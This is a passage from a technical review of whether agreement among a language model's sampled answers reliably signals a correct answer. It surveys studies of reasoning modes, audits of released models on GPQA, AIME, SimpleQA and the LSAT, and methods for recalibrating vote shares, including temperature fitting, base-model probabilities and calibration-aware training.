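A more direct test is to measure how often the right answer still won the vote when only one to three of the eight answers were right. For the 8B model, it won on 13% of these questions with reasoning off and 7% with reasoning on. For the 32B model, it won on 20% with reasoning off and 15% with reasoning on. We would expect these drops if coinciding errors made the right answer lose votes, but there were too few such questions to establish the effect, and Althoubi treats the result only as supporting evidence.

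A more useful vote is not a good reason to turn reasoning off. On MATH-500, a single answer from the 8B model with reasoning was right 95.7% of the time on average. A vote over eight answers without reasoning was right 89.4% of the time and used almost twice as many tokens.

### Does agreement still separate right from wrong?

Vote accuracy doesn't show whether agreement is a good warning signal. On MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement was slightly higher with reasoning off than on, at 0.952 against 0.918 for the 8B model and 0.956 against 0.939 for the 32B model. On the other four tests combined, the AUROC was about 0.06 higher with reasoning off for both models.

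Part of the combined difference may come from mixing tests of unequal difficulty. With reasoning off, the 8B model was right 76% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 19% of the time on AIME, where its wrong answers were widely scattered. Agreement can then separate right answers from wrong ones partly by separating MMLU-Pro questions from AIME questions. Within a single test, reasoning can still weaken discrimination, but it doesn't always. Turning reasoning off raised the AUROC on MMLU-Pro from 0.72 to 0.85 for the 8B model and from 0.77 to 0.87 for the 32B model. On GPQA-Diamond, the AUROC was almost the same in both modes, at 0.74 for the 8B model and 0.77 for the 32B model.

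Althoubi did not compare how well calibrated the vote shares were in the two modes. But the voting gain limits how much too low the average share can be. For the 8B model on MATH-500, it could be at most about five points too low with reasoning off and less than one point too low with reasoning on.

### The Olmo 3 test

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports a similar experiment on the Olmo 3 Think models, whose text had already lost most of its variety during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues switched reasoning off by supplying an empty reasoning block, then compared the visible responses with those produced with reasoning on. Without reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75%, but the SBERT distance between responses hardly changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. They concluded that the loss of variety is a property of the trained weights and that changing the response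 format doesn't reverse it.

This holds for the mathematics tests but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, so the added variety was of little use.

A measure of logical disagreement gave a different result. It is 0 when responses imply each other, 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they contradict each other. Turning reasoning off raised it from 0.70 to 0.87 on GSM8K and from 0.73 to 0.91 on MATH algebra problems. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that wrong answers were more varied, which would match the lower collision index in Qwen3 with reasoning off.

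But the measure covers all the responses, so more mistakes create more disagreement even if every mistake is the same. If 15 of 16 answers are right, 15 of the 120 pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and if 12 are right, that rises to 48 pairs. The drop from 15 to 12 right answers closely matches the fall in GSM8K accuracy, so lower accuracy could explain much of the increase in disagreement even if the wrong answers are no more varied.

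On GSM8K, voting captured about 6% of the possible gain with reasoning and 31% without, as we would expect if the errors had become more scattered. On MATH geometry problems, it captured 9% with reasoning and 7% without, which shows no such change. The Olmo 3 results are therefore compatible with Althoubi's finding, but confirming it would require the collision index for the Olmo 3 responses in both modes.

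An earlier experiment shows the same difficulty. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, suppressed the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and measured the entropy of its final answers under matched token limits. Suppression raised the entropy on AIME 2025 but lowered it on AMC 2023. This entropy is calculated over right and wrong answers together, so it can fall because the model becomes more accurate, because its errors coincide more often, or both.

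### Why the switch can't isolate reinforcement learning

Switching reasoning on or off changes how a model answers, but the weights carry the effects of its training in both modes. The higher collision index therefore shouldn't be read as an effect of the reinforcement learning that taught these models to reason. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four training stages for the 32B model, all of which shaped the weights used in both modes: SFT on long reasoning examples, reinforcement learning on 3,995 checkable problems, SFT on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task.

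The two modes also learned from different examples. In the third stage, the reasoning examples were selected responses from the model itself after its first round of reinforcement learning. The examples without reasoning came from a separate collection that included creative writing and role-playing. Some of the difference in collisions could therefore come from the training examples rather than the length of the reasoning. The Olmo 3 Think models had no comparable training in answering with an empty reasoning block, so part of their loss of accuracy may come from the unfamiliar format.

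Olmo 3 has released versions from each training stage. On GSM8K, the logical disagreement measure differed between the modes after SFT, before any reinforcement learning, at 0.77 with reasoning and 0.90 without. The final reinforcement learning stage then lowered it by 0.03 with reasoning and raised it by 0.06 without. By this imperfect measure, most of the gap between the modes evidently arose without reinforcement learning. To find out how reinforcement learning affects coinciding errors, researchers could calculate the collision index just before and just after that stage, using the same reasoning mode both times.

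## How often agreement misleads in released models

People who rely on sample agreement usually have only a finished model, often a commercial one, and can't compare it with earlier training stages. They need to know how often an answer is wrong even though most samples agree on it. Audits of released models have found rates from about 1% to well over half. The rate depends strongly on how hard the questions are for the model, so a figure from one test doesn't apply to another.

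### GPT-4.1 on hard science and mathematics

Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students in a graduate computer science course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which is multiple choice with four options, and AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Some students compared gpt-4.1 with the smaller gpt-4.1-mini on the same questions.

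| Test | Model | Average vote share | Accuracy of the plurality answer | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 |
| GPQA Diamond | gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 |
| AIME | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 |
| AIME | gpt-4.1 | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

The rank correlation measures how well the order of the vote shares matches which plurality answers were right. Zero means no relationship, but the maximum is below 1, because an answer can only be right or wrong. If few vote shares tie,

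rank correlation ≈ √(12a(1 − a)) × (AUROC − 0.5),

where a is the accuracy of the plurality answer. Even perfect discrimination would give a correlation of only 0.87 at an accuracy of 48%, and 0.65 at 17%. By this conversion, gpt-4.1 had an AUROC of about 0.6 on GPQA and 0.74 on AIME, compared with 0.7 and 0.85 for gpt-4.1-mini. Ding calls agreement a weak predictor throughout, but an AUROC of 0.85 is a useful signal. The result for gpt-4.1 on GPQA really is poor.

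On that test, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the plurality answer was wrong in 48% of those. The model's error rate over all results was 52%, so accepting only high-agreement answers would have lowered it by just four points. The same rule would have lowered gpt-4.1-mini's error rate from 48% to 36%. The smallest model, gpt-4.1-nano, was wrong in 50% of its high-agreement results, but only half of its results reached that level.

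These figures come from prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. When students added that instruction for gpt-4.1-mini, the error rate at 80% agreement or more fell from 39% to 28%. Nobody tried it with the full gpt-4.1. Ding did not test models trained to reason, so the 48% is a poor guide to how they behave.

A low AUROC also undermines systems that use agreement to choose between models. Ding simulated one that started with a cheaper model and passed low-agreement questions to a more expensive one. At best, it answered 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 40% for gpt-4.1-mini alone. Agreement was still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once a consensus had formed reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

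Two small open models did no better on GPQA Diamond. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and grouped the questions by agreement. In the highest-agreement group, the plurality answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama was right less often in that group than in its lowest-agreement group. Its plurality answer was right on only 31% of all the questions, barely above guessing, so there was little knowledge for agreement to reveal. Its highest-agreement group was also small, with only 21 of the 151 questions Bahuguna set aside to confirm the results.

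### Option order and shared mistakes

On a multiple-choice test, samples can agree partly because the model favours or avoids a position in the list. Ding checked this on 48 GPQA questions by shuffling the options twice and drawing 50 new samples for each order. The plurality answer stayed the same across the original and both shuffled orders on only 56% of the questions for gpt-4.1 and 35% for gpt-4.1-mini. Drawing 50 samples with one fixed order can't reveal this instability, because the options stay in the same positions every time.

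Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever its content. Shuffling also lowered accuracy, from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. Avoiding D doesn't explain that drop, since the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters both before and after shuffling. The models may have memorized some questions in their published form, but with 48 questions the drop could also be chance.

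Ding then took ten samples per question from three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7 had an average vote share of 0.94 and an accuracy of 58%, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, had an accuracy of 63%, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding sees the GPT-4.1 pattern again, with the most consistent model less accurate than the middle one. But the accuracy gap is only two questions, and Ding could not control the temperature.

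Models from different providers often made the same mistakes. On 14 questions that both gpt-4.1 and Sonnet got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, while their general preferences for certain letters would predict about five matches. All four models missed six of the 46 questions they had in common. Some of these may be errors in the answer key. For example, the key lists B for one question, but every model answered D. Such errors would make high agreement look less reliable than it is.

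The student data are also limited because students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. Ding therefore repeated the main comparison with recorded versions, on 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. The average vote share was again 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for gpt-4.1-mini, and both models were right 48% of the time. The rerun confirms that gpt-4.1's samples agreed more without being more accurate, but it was too small to confirm that gpt-4.1's agreement was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

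### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in every response. They compared a model's greedy answer with 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 responses had the same meaning. To test this, they checked whether each response implied the others. The questions came from SciQ and TriviaQA and had no answer options.

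They measured how well several signals separated right answers from each kind of error. One was semantic entropy, the entropy of the samples after grouping them by meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 against inconsistent wrong answers and 0.46 against self-consistent ones. Across four models and both datasets, the ranges were 0.82–0.92 and 0.36–0.54, respectively.

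As with Liu's unanimous questions, the low figures follow almost directly from the definition, because no right answer can have noticeably lower entropy than a self-consistent error. The decline in other signals is more informative. On the same Llama test, the AUROC of the average token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and that of a classifier trained on the model's internal activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Self-consistent errors therefore resemble right answers in other ways too, although the activations still contain some information that agreement lacks.

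Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about the same number of self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model is thus wrong less often, but checking for agreement can catch a smaller proportion of its errors. Sampling at a low temperature probably increased the number of self-consistent errors.

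These errors differed between models more than Ding's results suggest. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two findings are compatible because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and GPQA offers just three wrong options. Tan and colleagues counted every self-consistent error by one model, and the other model could answer correctly or give any wrong answer.

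### Tempting answers and chance agreement

A wrong answer can win a vote among a model's samples by chance, even if the model is equally likely to give each wrong option. It can also win because the model is especially likely to give one particular wrong option. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each cause contributes, using Ding's data and new samples from five open models, with several batches of samples for most questions.

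They averaged the plurality answer's vote share over the batches in which it was wrong. They then simulated batches in which the model was right as often as before on each question, but its wrong votes were spread evenly over the other options. A second simulation distributed the wrong votes as the model had distributed them in other batches for the same question. From both simulations, they kept only the batches in which a wrong answer won. The table converts some of their GPQA results into average vote shares for wrong plurality answers.

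| Model | Actual votes | Wrong votes spread evenly | Wrong votes follow the model's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 87% | 38% | 79% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 77% | 37% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93% | 42% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 67% | 39% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58% | 37% | 59% |

Chance alone would give a wrong plurality answer about 40% of the samples, so it can't explain shares of 80% or 90%. Most of the agreement comes from a stable preference for one wrong option on each question.

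On AIME, the same preferences reproduced 59–78% of the agreement on wrong answers in the GPT-4.1 models, but all of it in the open models. Zhang and colleagues contrast the two groups of models but stress that the sampling methods also differed. The sampling methods are the more likely explanation, because separate samples from one model with one prompt are independent, so the model's preferences should account for all the agreement, as they did for the open models. Students sampled the GPT-4.1 models with many different prompts, and each prompt could have shifted the preferred answer. When the researchers let preferences vary between batches, the simulation more than reproduced the remaining agreement on AIME.

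The open models differed greatly in how strongly their samples agreed on wrong answers, and test accuracy evidently doesn't predict this. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B gave the right answer in 47% and 42% of their GPQA samples. When the most common answer was wrong, an average of 93% of Gemma's samples gave it, compared with 58% of Qwen's. A user who trusts any answer with at least 80% agreement would therefore accept many more errors from Gemma.

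### Where high agreement was reliable

Some tuned models have done much better. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a factual test that later studies of base models also used. They asked four models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and compared how often the most frequent answer appeared with how often it was right. Accuracy rose with frequency in all four models. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accuracy and frequency were roughly equal. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

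Since o1-preview had been through extensive post-training, such training doesn't always leave vote shares badly inflated. But the counting method may have hidden some overconfidence by lowering the vote shares. Wei and colleagues treated answers as the same only if the text matched, so "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" would count as two answers, and about a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates.

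High agreement was also a reliable sign of a correct answer on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) drew five samples for each of 1,037 multiple-choice questions from ten older tests.

| Model | Questions with five matching answers | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 91.7% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 98.6% |

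Even if every wrong vote had been unanimous, only about 1–2% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. Shuffling the options changed these models' accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so Ding's finding about option order doesn't apply to every model and test. The models may have seen the older questions in training, but they did about as well on 77 questions that LSAC, which runs the test, published after their training cutoff.

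These unanimous answers were reliable mainly because the models made few mistakes. Ku reports that when a model missed a question, it typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. Agreement would then be a good estimate of accuracy across the whole test but a poor way to find the remaining errors. Voting still helped on the few questions where the answers split, raising GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%.

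Agreement can also separate correct from incorrect answers fairly well on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, it did so better for the Qwen3 models that Althoubi tested than for gpt-4.1.

### Commercial models from 2026

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured vote shares in five newer commercial models. They drew 50 responses per question and used GPT-5.4 to group answers by meaning. The table gives results for SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

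| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA calibration error | HLE accuracy | HLE calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.20 | 10.1% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.35 | 20.5% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.18 | 15.1% | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 22.9% | 0.36 | 6.9% | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.52 | 5.3% | 0.69 |

On SimpleQA, Claude's average vote share was 83.5%, about 35 points above its accuracy. That gap is as large as its calibration error, so its vote share exceeded its accuracy at nearly every level of agreement. On PopQA, which asks about less well-known people and things, the five models' calibration errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.48.

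Using the same samples to choose an answer and measure its share can cause part of such an error, because the winning answer's count tends to include some luck. To remove this bias, Wang and colleagues chose the answer with half of the samples and measured its share in the other half. The calibration error fell by no more than two points for any model and test, so nearly all of the overconfidence remained. When the models were asked to state their confidence, their statements had a larger calibration error than the held-out vote share in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test.

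None of the five models matched the rough calibration of o1-preview on SimpleQA. This doesn't show that newer models are worse, because grouping answers by meaning gives higher vote shares than matching their text. A fair comparison would use the same grouping method for both generations.

### Why an audit can't identify the cause

An audit of a finished model can measure how much its vote shares overstate its accuracy, but not how much of that gap tuning caused. That would require the same measurement on the model's base version, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't released for the commercial models in these studies. Comparing gpt-4.1 with gpt-4.1-mini doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, since both are tuned and they differ in other ways. Ding considers preference training a plausible reason for gpt-4.1's high agreement but doesn't claim to have identified the cause.

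The choice of questions can create overconfidence even without tuning. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got wrong. Suppose a calibrated model gives its plurality answer in 90% of samples on a group of questions and is right on 90% of them. If the same model supplies the four responses, a question whose plurality answer is right has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of passing the filter, while one whose plurality answer is wrong almost always passes. The model is right on about 76% of the remaining questions, but it still gives its plurality answer in 90% of samples. The effect should be weaker for models not used in the filtering, but it remains if they tend to make the same mistakes.

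Pretraining is another possible cause, since base models can also favour common misconceptions. Tan and colleagues list widespread misconceptions and supervised training as possible sources of self-consistent errors, but they test neither. Zhang and colleagues measure how strongly a model prefers a wrong option, but they don't trace where the preference came from.

The best reason to suspect tuning comes from the comparisons with known base models rather than from these audits. Nearly all the base models that answered directly had calibrated vote shares, on tests that included SimpleQA. The filtering of SimpleQA's questions therefore didn't make those models badly overconfident, so it is a less likely explanation for the commercial models' errors of 18 to 52 points. But the base models were different models, often much smaller, and were prompted differently. The developers could settle the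 question by drawing the same samples from their own base versions.

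## Ways to recover an informative signal

A user who finds that a model's vote shares are too high can correct them without knowing the cause. If the shares still rank right answers above wrong ones, a few hundred labelled questions are enough. But if right and wrong answers both get unanimous votes, the votes can't distinguish them, and the user needs information from different sampling, the model's token probabilities, its base version or further training.

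### Correcting vote shares with labelled questions

The simplest fix is to replace each vote share with the measured accuracy of answers that have that share. For example, in a set of 200 labelled questions with the same proportions as for the tuned model in the earlier four-group example, all 16 samples agree on 130 questions, and 105 of those answers are right. On the other 70, the vote share averages 0.86 and 45 answers are right. The calibration error is 0.20, as before. If the user reports a confidence of 81% for unanimous answers and 64% for the rest, the error on these questions falls to zero. But the 25 wrong unanimous answers still get the same confidence as the 105 right ones, because any rule that uses only the vote share must treat all 130 alike. A user who needs to be right 95% of the time can't find a suitable cut-off, since even the unanimous answers are wrong 19% of the time.

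*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes three ways to fit such a correction from past confidences and outcomes. The histogram method replaces each confidence with the past accuracy in its bin. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the log-odds of the confidence. To use it with votes, you have to adjust the shares, because a share of 1 has infinite log-odds. The histogram method requires at least ten cases per bin, but ten is very few. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 13 percentage points with ten answers and 3.5 with 130.

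*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that isotonic regression and Platt scaling cut calibration error on mathematics questions by roughly 40% to 90%. The confidence scores came from token probabilities and the model's judgement of its own answers, not from votes among samples, but the same methods work on any numerical confidence score.

A correction fitted on one kind of question may not work on others. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used correct answers to fit a correction to Llama 3.1's probabilities on one set of questions, then applied it to other sets, where the calibration error was on average 0.089 higher. Vote shares should have the same problem, since a model's unanimous answers can be nearly always right on an easy test and often wrong on a hard one.

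### More samples and higher temperatures

Drawing more samples can break ties in agreement between questions. In the four-group example, the tuned model's true vote shares are 0.967 on questions where its accuracy is 70% and 0.996 where it is 80%. Sixteen samples are often unanimous in both groups, but a hundred would contain an average of 3.3 dissenting answers per question in the less accurate group and 0.4 in the other. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with Llama 3.1 in which the AUROC of agreement rose from 0.69 with eight samples to 0.74 with 32.

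Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the share that agree, but it seldom changes which answer is most common. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports votes over nine responses to each MATH-500 question. The right answer was tied for the most votes on only 1% of the questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

A higher temperature makes dissenting answers more common, so fewer samples are needed. Tuning in the four-group example raised the answer probabilities to the fourth power. If each answer is a single token, a temperature of 4 exactly reverses this, so the share of 0.835 returns to 0.6 and 16 samples separate the groups as well as 16 samples from the base model did. But in longer responses, the temperature affects every token, including those that only complete a word or phrase, so a temperature of 4 would usually produce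 nonsense.

Practical, moderate temperatures have had less effect. In Liu's test described earlier, the tuned Qwen3 model's samples were still unanimous on 38% of questions at a temperature of 1.5. Liu also tried a temperature of 0.7 and nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. Unanimity rose slightly, from 28.5% to between 30% and 33.5%, and Liu concludes that no change in sampling can restore the lost variety. But these later settings make sampling less random, so their results can't show whether more randomness would help.

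Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tested higher sampling temperatures on three instruction-tuned models and three sets of factual questions. The average AUROC of semantic entropy fell slightly, from 0.712 at a temperature of 0.8 to 0.710 at 1.0 and 0.704 at 1.2, even though they drew 12 samples at the highest temperature and nine at the lowest. The added randomness apparently made right answers vary as well as wrong ones.

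Fitting the temperature to each model may work better. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) used questions with reference answers to choose a single temperature for each of three tuned models. One of their two methods picks the temperature that minimizes log loss on the reference answers. No further change in temperature would then lower the loss, which partly restores the condition behind a base model's calibration. They then sampled at the fitted temperature and grouped the answers by meaning. This improved both calibration and discrimination compared with fixed temperatures, such as the common choice of 0.5, and with more complex corrections that have many parameters. Vote share was one of the seven confidence measures they tested.

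A temperature can improve discrimination when questions have more than two options, because it can change the order of their confidences. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which fitted a temperature on 1,000 four-option questions, says that AUROC can't change because the order stays the same, but this is always true only with two options. For example, a model might give one question probabilities of 0.75 for the leading option and 0.083 for each of three others, and another question 0.70 and 0.30 for two options and nothing for the rest. At a temperature of 2, the leading probabilities become 0.50 and 0.60, so the order reverses. Temperature uses the whole distribution of answers, while a correction applied after the vote uses only the leading share.

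Higher temperatures also make answers less accurate. Undoing the tuning in the four-group example would lower single-answer accuracy from 74% to 65%. Li and colleagues avoided this loss by taking the answer from one response at a temperature of 0.05 and using the more random samples only to measure confidence.

### Token probabilities when the votes agree

If all the samples agree, the model's token probabilities may still show how close it came to answering differently. Suppose two questions each have two possible one-token answers, and the leading answer has a probability of 0.967 on the first question and 0.996 on the second. Sixteen samples will often be unanimous on both, but the entropy of the answer token is 0.145 nats for the first and 0.026 for the second. Calculating this entropy requires only one response, as long as the developer makes the probabilities available.

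An experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that probabilities can be informative even when they look almost identical. They asked a tuned four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether its TriviaQA answers were correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. They then sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In six of the groups the average confidence was 1.000 to three decimal places, yet accuracy rose steadily across them from 45% to 94%. The exact probabilities ranked the answers in those groups well, although sampling "Yes" or "No" 16 times would have given a unanimous vote for nearly every one.

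Token entropy worked less well in Liu's tests on TruthfulQA. On questions where all ten samples from the tuned Qwen3-14B model fell into one cluster, average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, which is weak but better than the 0.5 that agreement gets by definition. Across all 790 questions, token entropy scored 0.599 and cluster entropy 0.548. Results also varied by subject, and in half of the 24 categories the model tended to be more certain when it was wrong. With only about 14 questions per category, some of that variation must be chance.

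On GSM8K, Liu found that the highest token entropy in a response was a stronger signal, with an AUROC of 0.724. Keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest average entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Preferring shorter responses worked better, with an AUROC of 0.849 and an accuracy of 96.0% for the shortest half. Longer responses probably indicate harder problems or failed attempts. But length didn't predict accuracy on the factual questions, so a user would have to test which signal works for each kind of task.

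### Confidence from the base model

Tan and colleagues use a base model to measure confidence in a tuned model's answers. In ReEval, a version of their BaseCal method, the tuned model answers a question, and the base model then receives both the question and the answer. The confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to each token of the answer, given the text before it. If the tuned model answers "Canberra" with a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.7, the confidence is 0.7.

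ReEval requires running both models on every question. The other version, Proj, avoids this by approximating the base model's probabilities from the tuned model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes just before converting them to token probabilities. The researchers ran both models on the same questions and answers, then fitted a linear map from the tuned model's hidden states to the base model's. For a new question, Proj applies this map to the tuned model's hidden states and passes the result through the base model's final layer. Fitting the map took up to 10,000 questions per dataset but did not require knowing the correct answers.

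The researchers tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2 families. The table gives calibration errors averaged over the three models. The agreement column uses the semantic entropy of ten samples, rescaled between 0 and 1.

| Questions | Tuned model's probabilities | Agreement | Proj | ReEval | Temperature fitted with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
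| TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| WebQuestions | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| MMLU | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Both versions cut the error by about half on average, and Proj's error was practically the same on question sets it hadn't trained on. But a correction from labelled questions gave much better results on three of the five sets, as long as it was used on the set it came from.

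One reason for the remaining error may be that BaseCal averages over tokens. If an answer is a three-token name and the base model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.95 and 0.98, their average is 0.74, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.28. The average is higher because the later tokens are easy to predict once the name has begun. Another possible reason is that a base model's calibration applies to its own most common answer, which may differ from the tuned model's.

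Tan and colleagues did not report AUROC, but their Brier scores give some evidence of discrimination. For Llama on MMLU, ReEval and the fitted temperature had similar calibration errors (0.038 and 0.031), but ReEval had a much better Brier score (0.147 against 0.202). The base model's probabilities must therefore have separated right answers from wrong ones better. ReEval had no such advantage on TriviaQA, where the two Brier scores were almost equal.

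BaseCal works with probabilities, so its results don't show how well votes from the base model would perform. It also needs the base model's weights, which rules it out for most commercial models. Proj needs them at least to fit the map and supply the final layer. Tan and colleagues didn't test BaseCal on reasoning models.

Voting with samples from the base model is the most direct way to get its better-calibrated vote shares, but the answers are usually worse. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model's vote was about 13 points less accurate than a single answer from the finished Think model, and its vote shares were probably too low. Returning to an earlier version can reduce accuracy less if that version has already been through post-training, as in the runs of *Adapter Thickets*. In those runs, splitting the training over several adapters also avoided much of the loss.

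A compromise would be to keep the tuned model's answer and use the share of base-model samples that match it as the confidence. If the base model gives "Canberra" in 70% of its samples, the tuned model's "Canberra" gets a confidence of 70%. This estimate would be too low on problems that the base model usually fails but the tuned model has learned to solve.

Li and colleagues took two tuned versions of the same model and used disagreement among samples from one to predict errors by the other. The AUROC averaged 0.69, compared with 0.71 when the samples came from the version that gave the answer. Samples from the other version predicted errors better on all three question sets for Qwen2.5, but worse on all three for Llama 3.

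### Training wrong answers to disagree

The most ambitious approach changes the model so that agreement becomes informative again. Yu and colleagues call their method Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR). It adds a second term to the usual reward for correctness:

reward of a right answer = 1 + λ × (share of the other samples that agree with it)

reward of a wrong answer = λ × (share of the other samples that disagree with it).

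Suppose three of eight responses give the right answer, four give wrong answer A and one gives wrong answer B. With λ = 1, each right response gets a reward of 1 + 2/7, or 1.29. Each A gets 4/7, or 0.57, because four of the other seven responses disagree with it, and B gets 1 because all seven do. Ordinary RLVR gives both A and B zero. Under CSR, B's reward is above the average of 0.89, so the update makes B more likely even though it is wrong. CSR is meant to scatter wrong answers and concentrate right ones.

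The correctness term is essential because without it, a single right answer among seven different wrong ones would receive no reward, while each wrong answer would receive the full reward. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with only the agreement term, its accuracy fell from 19% to about 3%. In the full method, they gradually raised λ from 0.8 to 1.2. At the end of training, a single right answer among seven different wrong ones therefore receives 1, while each wrong answer receives 1.2, which may discourage rare correct answers. On HotpotQA, CSR raised Llama's accuracy to 27%, compared with 31% for ordinary RLVR.

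The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested them on that dataset and three others. They calculated confidence from 16 samples as e raised to the power of negative semantic entropy. Like the vote share, this measure equals 1 when the vote is unanimous, but it gives more weight to minority answers. For the earlier split of twelve, three and one, it is 0.50, compared with a vote share of 0.75. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

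| Model | Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Single-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.17 | 0.75 | 41.6% |
| | RLVR | 0.19 | 0.77 | 44.9% |
| | CSR | 0.11 | 0.83 | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 0.26 | 0.79 | 33.2% |
| | RLVR | 0.26 | 0.78 | 33.8% |
| | CSR | 0.11 | 0.87 | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.20 | 0.74 | 42.9% |
| | RLVR | 0.21 | 0.75 | 44.3% |
| | CSR | 0.13 | 0.80 | 44.3% |

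CSR improved calibration and discrimination for all three models, but accuracy was up to two points lower than with RLVR. It also made votes over few samples more useful. On HotpotQA, eight samples from the CSR-trained Llama gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.74 for 32 samples from the original model.

The benefits carried over to measures of agreement not used in training. However, the method needs known correct answers, and a judge model has to decide which responses match, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 samples. Replacing the judge with a count of shared words takes less compute and hardly changed calibration, but it lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06. All the tests used questions with short answers.

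### Fine-tuning on varied wording

Li and colleagues used a less direct method, fine-tuning models to word right answers in more varied ways. Their version of SFT pairs each question with several paraphrases of the right answer. In their version of DPO, the preferred response is a list of varied paraphrases and the rejected one is a list of near-copies. DPO narrowed the answers of other models described earlier, but these training pairs reward variety.

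The idea is that a model's samples can vary in wording alone if it has learned the answer, but will start to give different answers if it hasn't. The table shows how well the semantic entropy of nine samples identified wrong answers.

| Model and questions | Original | Ordinary SFT | Varied SFT | Varied DPO | Varied SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.761 | 0.772 |
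| Mistral 7B, SQuAD | 0.708 | 0.749 | 0.710 | 0.698 | 0.755 |
| Mistral 7B, NQ-Open | 0.657 | 0.660 | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.689 |
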